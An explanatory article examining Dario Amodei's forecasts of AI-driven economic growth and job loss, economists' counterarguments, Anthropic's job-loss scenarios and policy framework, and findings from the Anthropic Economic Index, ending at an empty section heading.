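# Dario Amodei and Anthropic on AI-driven growth and catastrophic risk

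## How Amodei expects AI to speed up economic growth

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. According to e-Discovery Team's *Dario Amodei’s Vision*, he earned a doctorate in biophysics at Princeton, did postdoctoral research at Stanford's medical school and became vice president of research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In 2021 he and his sister Daniela left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. Amodei expects advanced AI to make the world much richer and healthier, perhaps within a decade of its arrival, but he also thinks it could lead to disaster.

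Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all the goods and services a country produces in a year. GDP growth is the yearly percentage change in that value after inflation, and is about 2% in the United States. Catastrophic risk is the risk that AI causes harm on the scale of mass death, permanent tyranny or human extinction, either because people lose control of it or because someone misuses it.

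Amodei prefers his own term, "powerful AI", to "artificial general intelligence". In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he defines it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can use a computer as a remote employee would, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can direct robots and laboratory equipment. Millions of copies can run at once, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought such a system could come as early as 2026, but his predictions in the essay cover the 5 to 10 years after it arrives, whenever that is.

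### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei doubts that powerful AI would transform the world in seconds or days, because building hardware and running experiments takes time. He finds it just as implausible that AI would add very little. He proposes asking, for each task, how much faster the work would go with more intelligence and everything else unchanged. He calls this the marginal returns to intelligence, borrowing the term economists use for labor and capital. These returns are small when something else is in short supply, just as an air force that is short of planes gains little by hiring pilots.

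In his account, five things can play the part of the missing planes:

- The speed of the outside world. Cells grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the result of the one before.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator measurements to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system small errors compound, so even a huge increase in computing power extends a forecast only slightly.
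- Human constraints. Laws, habits and governments slow things down, sometimes for good reason. Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear held back nuclear power.
- Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors per square centimeter before it becomes unreliable.

Most of these limits loosen with time. A clever enough researcher can find a way to test in a dish what used to require a live animal, or design a bigger particle accelerator. Amodei therefore expects the limits to slow AI heavily at first, then less as it finds ways around all of them except physical laws.

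Amodei thinks the returns to AI are highest in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a tool or technique such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in the field. These discoveries seem to him to depend on talent, because a tiny number of researchers make them, often repeatedly and often in scrappy projects that nobody thought promising. Many could have come sooner. Biologists knew about CRISPR in bacteria from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could edit genes with it. He therefore guesses that AI doing the whole job of a biologist, including designing experiments and directing the people or robots who run them, could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold. At ten times the usual pace, biology would make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

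Amodei is very skeptical that AI will produce a century of progress in a single year, since experiments take time and some have to follow others. He worries less about clinical trials than one might expect, because he thinks much of their length comes from testing drugs that barely work. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months.

Amodei's argument is weakest where he infers the multiplier from history. CRISPR shows that at least one major discovery could have been made earlier if someone had noticed it. It doesn't show how many more there are, and cases where talented researchers had to wait for data don't become well known. Amodei believes there are hundreds of such discoveries, and he presents the whole estimate as a guess.

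Amodei is less confident about economies. He writes that technology has obviously high returns to intelligence, whereas an economy involves many human constraints and a lot of complexity. He doubts that an AI could solve the "socialist calculation problem", the difficulty of centrally planning an economy without market prices, and he doesn't think governments should hand economic policy to an AI even if it could.

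### The 20% goal for poor countries

Amodei gives his growth numbers in the 2024 essay's section on poverty. He notes that GDP per head is about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States, and he would consider it a terrible moral failure if AI enriched only the rich countries. His precedent for faster growth is East Asia, where several economies grew by about 10% a year in the late 20th century. Planners there relied on a few policies, such as promoting exports, and Amodei finds it plausible that AI advisers to finance ministries and central banks could match or exceed that growth.

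Amodei's "dream scenario" is 20% annual growth across the developing world. Half would come from AI-enabled economic decisions and half from the natural spread of AI-accelerated technology, including better medicine. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current GDP per head in 5 to 10 years and lift much of the rest of the developing world above the current American level.

The sums come out less generously. Amodei gives no figure for China, whose GDP per head was roughly $13,000 when he wrote.

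| Case | Start | After 5 years | After 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, GDP per head grows 20% a year | $2,000 | $5,000 | $12,400 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa, total GDP grows 20%, population 2.5% | $2,000 | $4,400 | $9,700 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa at the East Asian rate of 10% per head | $2,000 | $3,200 | $5,200 |
| Starting income needed to reach the US level in ten years at 20% | $12,100 | $30,100 | $75,000 |

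Sub-Saharan Africa would reach about China's level only at the very end of Amodei's range, and only if the 20% is growth per person. If it is growth in total GDP, as he wrote, population growth would offset a good part of it. The claim about passing the United States holds only for countries already at about $12,100 per person, nearly as rich as China. India, at around $2,500, would end the decade near $15,500.

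It also may not be valid to add the two halves of Amodei's 20%. Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI pointed out in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?* that double-digit growth has happened many times, but as catch-up growth, where a poor country adopts what richer ones have already invented. The East Asian 10% therefore probably already includes both good policy and imported technology, the two sources of growth that Amodei adds together. Reaching 20% would take much more new technology, or much better policy, than East Asia had.

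Amodei warns that corruption and poverty reinforce each other, that weak institutions can make a good plan fail, and that governments may not want an AI's advice. He also concedes that automation is a problem for countries that have not yet industrialized. This weakens his own precedent, because the East Asian economies grew by selling factory goods made with cheap labor, and robots may keep other countries from doing the same. He says 20% growth won't happen by default and calls it a goal that everyone would have to work for.

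### From a goal to a forecast

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a sequel about risks published in January 2026, Amodei calls much faster growth almost guaranteed and writes that he had suggested in the earlier essay that sustained growth of 10 to 20% a year may be possible. His earlier claim was narrower, since the 2024 figures described East Asia's past growth and a dream for poor countries. He gives the 2026 range in a passage about the economy in general, where he also warns that the growth could leave many people without work. A month later, in the *New York Times*, he spoke of something like 10 to 15%, which the economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, treat as a prediction for advanced economies.

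This is a far bolder claim for a rich country. The United States can't grow by catching up with richer economies, so its growth has to come from new inventions. AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction* quotes Matt Clancy's calculation that ten years of 20% growth equal about 90 years of progress at the usual 2%. Ten years at 10% equal about 48. This is close to what Amodei predicted for biology, where he expected 50 to 100 years of progress in a decade. Here the prediction covers the whole economy, where in 2024 he had less confidence in his framework.

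Growth theory allows for AI to speed up growth. In the standard equation, output is Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labor, A is the state of technology and α measures how strongly output responds to capital. Normally α is well below 1, and each extra machine adds less than the last because there are only so many people to work with it. If AI can do all the work, buying more hardware also adds workers. Labor then drops out of the equation, α rises to 1, and doubling the hardware doubles output. Some of that output buys more hardware, which raises output again.

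Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) add research to this loop, since AI workers can also improve A. They weighed nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none decisively rules out growth about ten times faster than today's. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) explains how delicate the result is. Erdil and Besiroglu can get runaway growth with an α as low as 0.68 because they add 0.32 for the returns to research, for a total of 1. If research returns shrink as the easy ideas run out, the total falls below 1 and growth again faces diminishing returns. However, the essay disputes growth of 30% a year, which is faster than Amodei predicts, and its author expects a dramatic, temporary speed-up.

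### The economists' case against double digits

Ben Moll, of the London School of Economics, and Alex Imas published their essay on September 9, 2026. They think the explosion in AI capabilities has already begun and will continue, and they agree that an ordinary undergraduate growth model can produce an economic explosion, but they dispute the timeline. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years, and 4 to 5% a more reasonable baseline for that period.

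They ask readers to think first about how much richer we will be in 15 years, rather than about growth rates. Becoming twice as rich sounds like a lot, but it takes only 4.7% growth a year. Becoming ten times as rich takes 16.6% a year, which over 30 years would make us a hundred times as rich. Amodei's 10 to 20% would multiply the economy by between 4 and 15 in 15 years. This calculation is a useful check on people who quote growth rates casually, but it is weaker against Amodei, who started from an amount of progress, a century's worth, and would presumably accept the multiple.

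The more important part of their argument is a list of five conditions that must all hold for double-digit growth. Automation has to spread fast through the whole economy. People have to keep spending heavily on the things AI automates. Somebody has to buy the extra output, and firms have to invest to produce it. AI-driven cyber incidents must not destroy too much value. And AI has to automate research so thoroughly that technological progress accelerates sharply.

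The condition about spending is the least intuitive and, I think most economists would agree, the most important.

 When a product becomes nearly free, people spend a smaller share of their income on it, and further improvements in making it hardly move GDP. Money shifts to whatever still takes human time or scarce materials. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call these slow parts "weak links". A rough sum gives the idea. Suppose AI did half of all work for nothing and the workers it freed moved over to the other half. Output would double, which over 15 years is the 4.7% again. For a tenfold rise AI would have to take over 90% of all work, nursing and plumbing included. (This leaves out ordinary growth and new investment.)

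Computers are the most commonly cited precedent for AI's effect on growth. Jones remarks in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) that a desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. American growth still stayed near 2%.

How much the weak links limit growth is an empirical question, and model estimates vary widely. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, automating 30% of tasks is enough for growth above 20%, even with some bottlenecks included, but Epoch AI calls some of its results far too aggressive to be plausible. In Anthropic's own model, presented in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), growth reaches 15% only in the "extreme" scenario.

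Moll suspects that many people in the industry expect double-digit growth because they extrapolate from their own surroundings. In *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy*, Nolan (2026) reports his comparison with German industry insiders, who Moll says made the same mistake in the gas crisis of 2022. Anthropic's surroundings are unusual, since AI was doing 90% of the programming behind its products by January 2026, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But the forecast could be right even if Moll has correctly explained why people believe it. Not everyone in the industry shares this view, either. In the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in each of five groups, including AI company employees, expected growth of 2.5% a year, which is less than Moll and Imas expect.

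### What Amodei can answer

Amodei's framework already includes much of this case. A weak link is the same thing as a limiting factor, and he never claimed that intelligence alone would be enough. He adds that the limits ease over time. Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100, so the disagreement is about how fast the bottlenecks ease over the next decade or so. Amodei's framework has no number for that outside biology.

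In his 2026 essay, Amodei accepts that some companies will take years to adopt AI, but he argues that businesses are taking it up much faster than any earlier technology and that start-ups will either help the slow firms or replace them. The evidence is mixed. Nolan cites figures from the payments company Ramp showing that the share of businesses paying for AI rose by only 0.4 percentage points in August 2026, to 56.1%. One month of card and invoice data is weak evidence, though. It is more telling that Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, expects AI to spread through the economy more slowly than most people assume.

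He can also dispute the computer precedent. Computers took over calculation and record-keeping and left most thinking to people, whereas Amodei describes AI as a general substitute for human labor, which would soon be good at the new jobs too. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey makes a related complaint about the weak-links paper, that nothing about its model is particularly "AI" and a growth economist would have recognized its building blocks ten years ago. If AI can replace workers in all kinds of work, the five conditions also stop being independent, because automated research would speed up robotics, and better robots would automate the physical jobs that were holding everything else back.

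The faster growth Amodei expects depends heavily on AI improving itself, and his view of that effect has changed. In a 2024 footnote, he expected it to be smaller than people might imagine, because factors other than intelligence would eventually limit it. By 2026, he wrote that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor on its own.

Amodei's five factors all concern how fast things can get done, and none covers what people will pay for. If customers want a human nurse or a house in a particular street, more intelligence doesn't help much.

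GDP may be a poor measure of what Amodei hopes for. Philip Trammell argued in August 2026 that growth and prosperity are less connected than many people realize. A cheap cure for a disease that now needs years of expensive care could lower measured output for a while. Amodei's medical predictions could therefore come true in a decade when measured growth is unremarkable.

Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, finds no AI boom in the productivity data so far and doesn't expect one until companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building new things with it. In *AI Won't Fix Our Debt* (2026), the economist Justin Wolfers was also still waiting for the boom in late November. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) explains that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because it counts the huge spending on equipment, and understate AI's wider effect on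 productivity. None of this tests Amodei's forecast yet, because the forecast only covers the period after powerful AI arrives.

Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll and a partner staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if American GDP per head grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Their side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of that above 20%. The bet is a stricter test than Amodei's range, because several years of 12% growth would bear out his forecast but MacAskill's side would still lose.

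## Why fast growth could come with high unemployment

In an ordinary recession, output and jobs fall together. Amodei fears that AI could instead make the economy grow faster than ever while many people can't find work, because the machines producing the extra output would also do work that people used to be paid for.

### How Amodei's warning developed

In 2024 Amodei was fairly relaxed about the near future. *Machines of Loving Grace* relies on comparative advantage, the principle that it is more productive to leave people the tasks where machines have the smallest advantage over them. Suppose a computer can do as much research as 100 scientists but only as much bookkeeping as two bookkeepers. While computing is scarce, it makes sense to use it for research and leave the bookkeeping to people. *What will remain for people to do* extends this argument to a world where AI is more productive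 at every task, and adds that customers may prefer humans to provide some services and make moral judgments.

Comparative advantage implies that people will have some work, but not that it will pay a decent wage. If that hour of computing comes to cost $10, nobody has a reason to pay a bookkeeper more than $5 an hour. In the passage Manton (2024) quotes in *Dario Amodei on powerful AI*, Amodei wrote that people can "today" still contribute through comparative advantage, but he expected AI to become too cheap and too capable for this to last.

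By May 2025 Amodei thought there was much less time. He told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10 to 20% within one to five years. He considered it very possible that cancer would be cured, the economy would grow at 10% and the budget would be balanced while a fifth of people were out of work. Axios said employers would first stop creating positions and stop replacing people who leave, then give existing jobs to AI agents. Amodei also worried about the effect on democracy, which he thinks depends on ordinary people having economic leverage.

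Amodei repeated the 50% forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology*, as Fortune (2026) reported that January, and explained why AI might differ from earlier machines. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, quotes his description of AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". When tractors took over farm work, people could move to factories, and later to offices. According to Ojha's summary in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, Amodei argues that AI competes for all the alternative jobs at once and will also be good at most of the new ones. He adds that AI is advancing from lower to higher levels of ability, so it may outcompete people below a certain level of general ability in every profession, and retraining would do little to help them.

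In May 2026 Amodei sounded milder. If AI does 90% of a job, he said, people will do the other 10% and become about ten times as productive. This relies on the Jevons paradox, in which making something cheaper to use raises demand so much that total use goes up. Fortune (2026) gave the example that month of lawyers: cheaper legal services would attract more clients and create work for more lawyers. But if each lawyer gets through ten times as much work, the profession will shrink unless demand for legal work rises at least tenfold.

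A month later, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* of a "decent possibility" that AI causes significant and enduring job loss whatever companies do to prevent it. Lichtenberg calls this an escalation, though Amodei no longer gave numbers or a deadline. He was more pessimistic in suggesting that the loss might be permanent, an "intrinsic property" of a technology that broadly replicates human thinking. In a footnote, he says the speed of AI may overwhelm both comparative advantage and the Jevons paradox.

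In the same essay, Amodei suspects that powerful AI will make growth easy and sharing it hard, and that the economy could get stuck on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". Governments currently treat growth as fragile, so they weigh every plan to reduce inequality against the harm that higher taxes might do.

### How Anthropic's economists model it

Three months later, Anton Korinek and colleagues published a model that connects growth to job loss. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, counts Korinek and Amodei among "the alarmed" in the debate about AI and work. But another co-author, Anthropic's head of economics Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year.

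Their model treats the economy as a huge number of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. Each task is done by labor or capital, whichever is cheaper. AI can help a worker do a task faster (augmentation) or do it in the worker's place (automation). When a task is automated, the money that would have gone to wages goes to whoever owns the machines. In the model, AI directly affects only cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ about 62% of American workers.

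The tasks complement one another, so the slow ones act as weak links in Jones and Tonetti's sense. The economists express this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which means that a task's share of spending falls as the task gets cheaper. At an elasticity of 1, the share would stay the same.

Here is an invented illustration. An economy consists of two equally weighted tasks, both done by people, and AI halves the cost of the first. Wages and the cost of capital stay fixed. The price of a unit of output, previously 1, becomes

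P = (½ × 0.5^0.5 + ½ × 1^0.5)² ≈ 0.73

The same money now buys 1/0.73 times as much, so output rises by about 37%. If the first task became free, its term would drop out, P would fall to 0.25 and output would quadruple. Nothing further that AI did to the first task could raise output beyond that. (If the tasks couldn't substitute for each other at all, output would only double.)

The 37% gain is the same whether AI helps the workers or replaces them, but many more workers have to change tasks if it replaces them. Spending on the cheaper task drops from 50% to 41% of the total, so about 9 workers in every 100 have to move to the other task if AI only helps. If AI replaces people, all 50 who did the cheaper task have to move.

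With an elasticity below 1, demand for a cheaper task never grows enough to keep all its workers busy, so the Jevons paradox can't save these jobs. That elasticity is an assumption, and Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates fall both below and above 1. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, an interactive version of the model, reports that some of the economists who reviewed a draft doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all.

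Workers who lose a cognitive job must search for another one, often in a different line of work. In the model, their search outside cognitive occupations is only 17% as effective as their search within them, even in normal times. Pay also adjusts slowly. The gap between actual cognitive wages and the level at which everyone would find work halves each year. Until it closes, firms lay off people they would have kept at lower pay. Unemployment rises when cognitive occupations shed workers faster than other occupations take them on.

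### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues run the model with three sets of assumptions. All results are for the start of 2030, and the comparisons are with an economy without AI.

| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all tasks done with AI | 0% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Automated share of those tasks | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
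| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share of national income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage compared with no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive occupations | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in all other occupations | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

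In the extreme scenario, the labor share (the part of national income that goes to workers) falls by a quarter while GDP rises by about a third. Workers as a group therefore earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, and the whole gain goes to owners of capital. Electricians and nurses' aides do well because the economy needs more of them and displaced office workers are slow to retrain.

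Only the extreme scenario reaches the 10 to 20% unemployment Amodei warned of, and it is near the bottom of that range. For comparison, the American annual rate peaked at slightly below 10% after the 2008 financial crisis. The scenario also has faster growth and lower unemployment than the future he described to Axios, in which growth is 10% and a fifth of people are jobless. The model can't test his claim about entry-level jobs because it treats all workers within an occupational group as identical.

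The extreme scenario would require AI to spread very rapidly. The economists estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with about 14% of the economy's tasks and that people used it about a tenth of the time, or for 1.4% of all work. That share would have to rise about twentyfold in three and a half years to reach 30% by the start of 2030. Anthropic says this would probably require AI that improves itself, and some reviewers thought the scenario was better read as a thought experiment.

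The results for workers also depend on two assumptions that have little to do with AI's abilities: how quickly companies can add capital such as chips and data centers, and how fast pay adjusts. If companies struggle to build enough capital, the owners of existing capital can charge more for it, and the average wage in the extreme scenario ends up 9% below the no-AI level. If capital is available without limit at the usual return, the average wage ends up 30% above that level. If wages for cognitive work could fall immediately, total unemployment would be only 3.1%, but those wages would be 42% lower. With very rigid wages, unemployment would reach 15.2%.

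The economists attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also leave out catastrophic risk, advances in robotics and the possibility that jobless people spend less, which costs others their jobs. That drop in spending would bring unemployment closer to Amodei's figures, and better robots could take some of the jobs that displaced workers move into in the model.

The model differs most from Amodei's account in the role of science. His case for fast growth rests on AI accelerating research, but in the model this adds very little by 2030. Research receives a set share of GDP, so a larger economy buys more of it, but new ideas get harder to find and take decades to yield benefits. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, because research in their model can't produce better AI. They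 instead include any gains from self-improving AI in their assumptions about how productive AI becomes.

As a result, nearly all the extra growth in the model comes from doing existing work more cheaply, which also displaces workers. If Amodei is right about science, part of the growth would come from new medicines and materials, and the economy could grow quickly with less unemployment than the model predicts for that growth rate.

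Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and fed their answers into the model. The median respondent expected AI to match professionals on six of eight listed tasks by 2030, and expected people to use it for 40% of the work it could do. A worker displaced by AI would need about eight months to find a job in a new occupation, compared with three months for a normal job search. Among the 3,259 people who answered every question, the median result was GDP 8.6% above the no-AI level and unemployment of 4.6%, very close to the substantial scenario. This isn't strong evidence against Amodei, because the respondents were predicting what AI would do and the unemployment figure depends partly on settings the economists chose. About 10% of respondents gave answers in line with the extreme scenario.

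### A much slower version of the same worry

*How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, considers four scenarios for the American economy over 30 years. In the most severe one, AI permanently displaces many workers, and all the additional income goes to owners of capital in the richest fifth of the population. The unemployment rate rises by only 2 percentage points, while the share of people working or looking for work falls by 4 points. GDP is about 9% higher than it would otherwise have been after one decade and 35% higher after three. Anthropic's extreme scenario produces nearly as large a gain by 2030 and raises the unemployment rate by 8 points.

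Dynan and colleagues don't rule out anything faster. Their scenarios are illustrative, with no probabilities attached, and start from official budget projections in which AI adds only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Their explanation of why speed matters supports Amodei's concern. If demand for a skill fades slowly, older workers retire and young people choose other careers, so employers lay off relatively few people. If demand collapses within a few years, these changes can't happen fast enough to limit layoffs.

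Their severe scenario also shows that the unemployment rate can understate harm. Most of the job loss in that scenario would never appear in the rate, because people who have given up looking for work don't count as unemployed.

### Anthropic's policy proposals

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published an *Economic Policy Framework* for the United States, whose proposed responses depend mainly on the unemployment rate. The company also recommends watching wages, labor force participation and the labor share.

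At about 5% unemployment, when headline figures still look normal, Anthropic wants the government to give far more Americans investment accounts, which could hold shares in AI companies. It also proposes wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who lose a job and take one that pays less, and tax credits for companies that move workers into new roles instead of laying them off. Anthropic acknowledges that the investment accounts need years to grow, so they would do little for someone who lost a job soon.

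At about 10%, Anthropic would prioritize longer unemployment insurance that extends automatically when conditions worsen, and monthly payments for people whose benefits have run out. If disruption happens faster than the economy can adapt, it would also support regulations and incentives that control how fast firms displace workers. It wants these to apply to every firm, because a firm that held back alone would lose business to competitors.

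This is a striking position for a company that sells the technology, but 10% is a late point to start. In the extreme scenario, almost all the damage comes after 2027, so unemployment would rise from normal to nearly 12% in about two years. Amodei complains in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act. Anthropic's answer is to design the measures in advance, but its recommendations are designed for AI that already exists or will arrive within about a year, which may be much weaker than the AI Amodei warns about.

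The third tier covers unemployment above any historical peak. Anthropic supports longer benefits and more public spending on work such as teaching and care, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for new taxes and redistribution. The options it lists include a higher capital gains tax, levies on AI use, a universal basic income and a public fund that owns stakes in AI-driven businesses. Amodei was more specific in 2025, when he suggested to Axios a "token tax" of perhaps 3% of AI companies' revenue from their models. Cash payments may not be the most popular option. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey that asked 12,000 Americans to imagine AI and robots doing almost all paid work. A guaranteed public job was the first choice of 39%, and 31% preferred a universal monthly payment.

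Amodei writes that fast growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity. The extreme scenario partly supports this, because the economy gains almost three times what cognitive workers lose. Moving about 9% of GDP to them each year would restore their income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. But growth yields less tax when it goes to capital. In their severe scenario, Dynan and colleagues assume a 15% tax rate on the extra capital income, while the richest fifth of households pay an average of about 26%.

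The harder case is AI that replaces many people without being much better than they were. Korinek and colleagues combine the substantial scenario's AI with the extreme scenario's disruption and a shortage of capital. GDP then rises by only 7.2%, and compensating cognitive workers would use up 84% of the gain. Amodei's essay concentrates on the danger of very fast growth, but slower growth could leave much less money to help the people who lose out.

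Anthropic pledged $350 million alongside the framework in its *Policy on the AI Exponential*. Of this, $200 million will fund research and trials of promising policies, and $150 million will fund a fellowship program for people early in their careers. Compensating cognitive workers in the extreme scenario would cost about $4 trillion a year.

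## What Anthropic's Economic Index and job data show so far

Since February 2025, the Anthropic Economic Index has summarized the kinds of work people ask Anthropic's models to do. It doesn't show whether anyone loses a job as a result. For that, economists need payroll records, government surveys and interviews with employers. These sources suggest that some employers are hiring fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI, but economists haven't found a rise in overall unemployment that they can trace to AI.

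### How Anthropic builds the Index

The first report, *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025), which Amodei co-authored, analyzed one million conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude in December 2024 and January 2025. Clio, a program that uses Claude to read conversations and shows researchers only totals, matched each conversation to one of nearly 20,000 tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. To protect privacy, the researchers left out any task with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five users.

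Clio also classified conversations as automation or augmentation, based on how people worked with Claude. Automation covers conversations where someone hands over a whole task, such as translating a document, or only reports back what needs fixing. Augmentation covers those where someone learns about a subject, improves a draft with Claude or asks it to check their work. In the first results, 57% of conversations were augmentation and 43% were automation.

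Computer and mathematical tasks made up 37% of Claude use, though only about 4% of American employees work in those occupations. In 36% of occupations, people used Claude for at least a quarter of the listed tasks, and in 4% they used it for at least three quarters. Physical therapists barely met the lower threshold, because Claude helped with research and patient education but not with hands-on treatment. The matching also doesn't identify who was asking, so some questions that Clio classifies as dietitians' work come from people who want to lose weight.

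### How use has changed

The table tracks conversations on Claude.ai, the version of Claude that people use directly. Its starting shares differ slightly from those in the first report because a few conversations fit neither label.

| Month of data | Automation | Augmentation | Ten most common tasks, share of use | Occupations with at least a quarter of tasks seen so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
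| January 2025 | 41% | 56% | 21% | 36% |
| August 2025 | 49% | 47% | 23% | – |
| November 2025 | 45% | 52% | 24% | 49% |
| February 2026 | – | 53% | 19% | 49% |

Half of the August jump, which had looked like the start of a trend, later disappeared. Anthropic (2026) suggested in its January report that new features such as file creation and memory had encouraged more back-and-forth. It had also switched to a newer Claude model for the labelling. Anthropic says such switches usually have modest effects, but a change of four percentage points is small enough that the switch could explain it.

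Automation can also grow elsewhere while its share on Claude.ai stays steady. Programmers have been moving their work to the API, which lets companies build Claude into their own software. In 2025, Anthropic classed 77% of business use on the API as automation. That share fell sharply in February 2026, but PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified.

For its June 2026 report, Anthropic (2026) changed its sampling and looked more closely at how much people delegate. The median conversation that produces a blog post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth in ordinary chat or Cowork, Anthropic's tool for office tasks, but the median session in Claude Code, its programming tool, has a single human prompt. The difference in autonomy persists when the products use the same model, so the choice of product may affect automation more than the choice of model.

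The spread across occupations seems to have stalled. The count, which is cumulative and can't fall, barely rose in February 2026. In its March report on that data, Anthropic (2026) found that almost every task had already appeared in an earlier sample. The ten most common tasks made up a smaller share of use, partly because coding moved to the API and newer users asked more personal questions, such as about sports results.

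Counting tasks is a crude way to judge how much of a job AI can do, so Anthropic also weights each task by how much time workers spend on it and how often Claude succeeds at it. Data entry workers rank near the top on this measure. Claude covers only two of their nine tasks, but one of those takes up most of their day. Microbiologists rank lower than they would on a simple count because their most time-consuming work is in the laboratory. Claude itself judges whether it succeeded, which makes the measure less reliable than it looks.

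### Rich and poor countries

Amodei's goal of 20% growth in poor countries depends partly on AI reaching them quickly. In the November 2025 data, a country with 1% more GDP per head typically had 0.7% more Claude use per head. If that holds across the whole range, Amodei's income figures imply that people in the United States use Claude about 13 times as much as people in sub-Saharan Africa, a smaller gap than the 37-fold difference in income. Anthropic found that the gap in use between countries did not narrow between August and November 2025, and by February the 20 countries with the heaviest use had increased their share of population-adjusted use from 45% to 48%.

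Claude use is becoming more even across American states, but Anthropic now expects it to take five to nine years to become roughly equal, up from an earlier estimate of two to five.

Late starters may also get less out of each conversation. People who signed up at least six months earlier succeed about 5 percentage points more often, and 3 to 4 points more often when Anthropic compares similar tasks. If practice explains the difference, countries that adopt AI late will have to catch up in skill as well. But the early users may have been better at these tasks from the start, and people who got poor results may have given up.

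This is only a weak test of Amodei's hope. Someone in Nairobi who uses a free Chinese model doesn't appear in the Index, and a vaccine discovered with AI would help people who have never used a chatbot. But the country data don't support the idea that the technology will spread evenly on its own.

### A modest productivity estimate

Anthropic's productivity estimate is far below the growth Amodei expects. Its economists had Claude estimate how long people would need for each task with and without AI. On Claude.ai, the averages were 15 minutes with AI and 3.1 hours without it. The economists first estimated that such savings would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth across the economy over ten years. In January 2026 they took failed tasks into account and lowered the estimate to about 1.0 percentage point.

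An extra percentage point of productivity growth a year would make an hour of work about 10% more productive after a decade than it would otherwise be. The economy would grow by that much in one year at the bottom of Amodei's 10 to 20% range.

The estimate assumes that AI stays as capable as it was in November 2025, while Amodei expects it to improve. It also counts only time saved on existing tasks, leaving out new inventions, the main source of growth in his account. Other assumptions make the number too high. Claude is estimating its own usefulness, and people mostly bring it tasks they expect it to handle. A worker who finishes a report two hours early may not produce anything else in that time.

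### What usage data leave out

Handa and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see what people do with Claude's answers. A teacher who prepares a lecture with Claude may spend just as long giving it. The Index contains no data on wages, layoffs or job openings, and O*NET's fixed list of tasks doesn't include new kinds of work.

Claude's users are also unusual. In 2026 Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 users to their conversations. Roughly 30% of these users had computer or mathematical jobs, and only 12% were women. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their job within a year, slightly below the normal American rate of job loss. They worried more about junior colleagues. Over a third thought a junior colleague had more than a 60% chance of losing their job.

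Anthropic acknowledges in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) that AI companies hold most of the data and often use it to answer their own questions. In a pilot that year, three outside research groups designed studies of Claude use and analyzed the results, while Anthropic collected the data.

### Jobs and hiring

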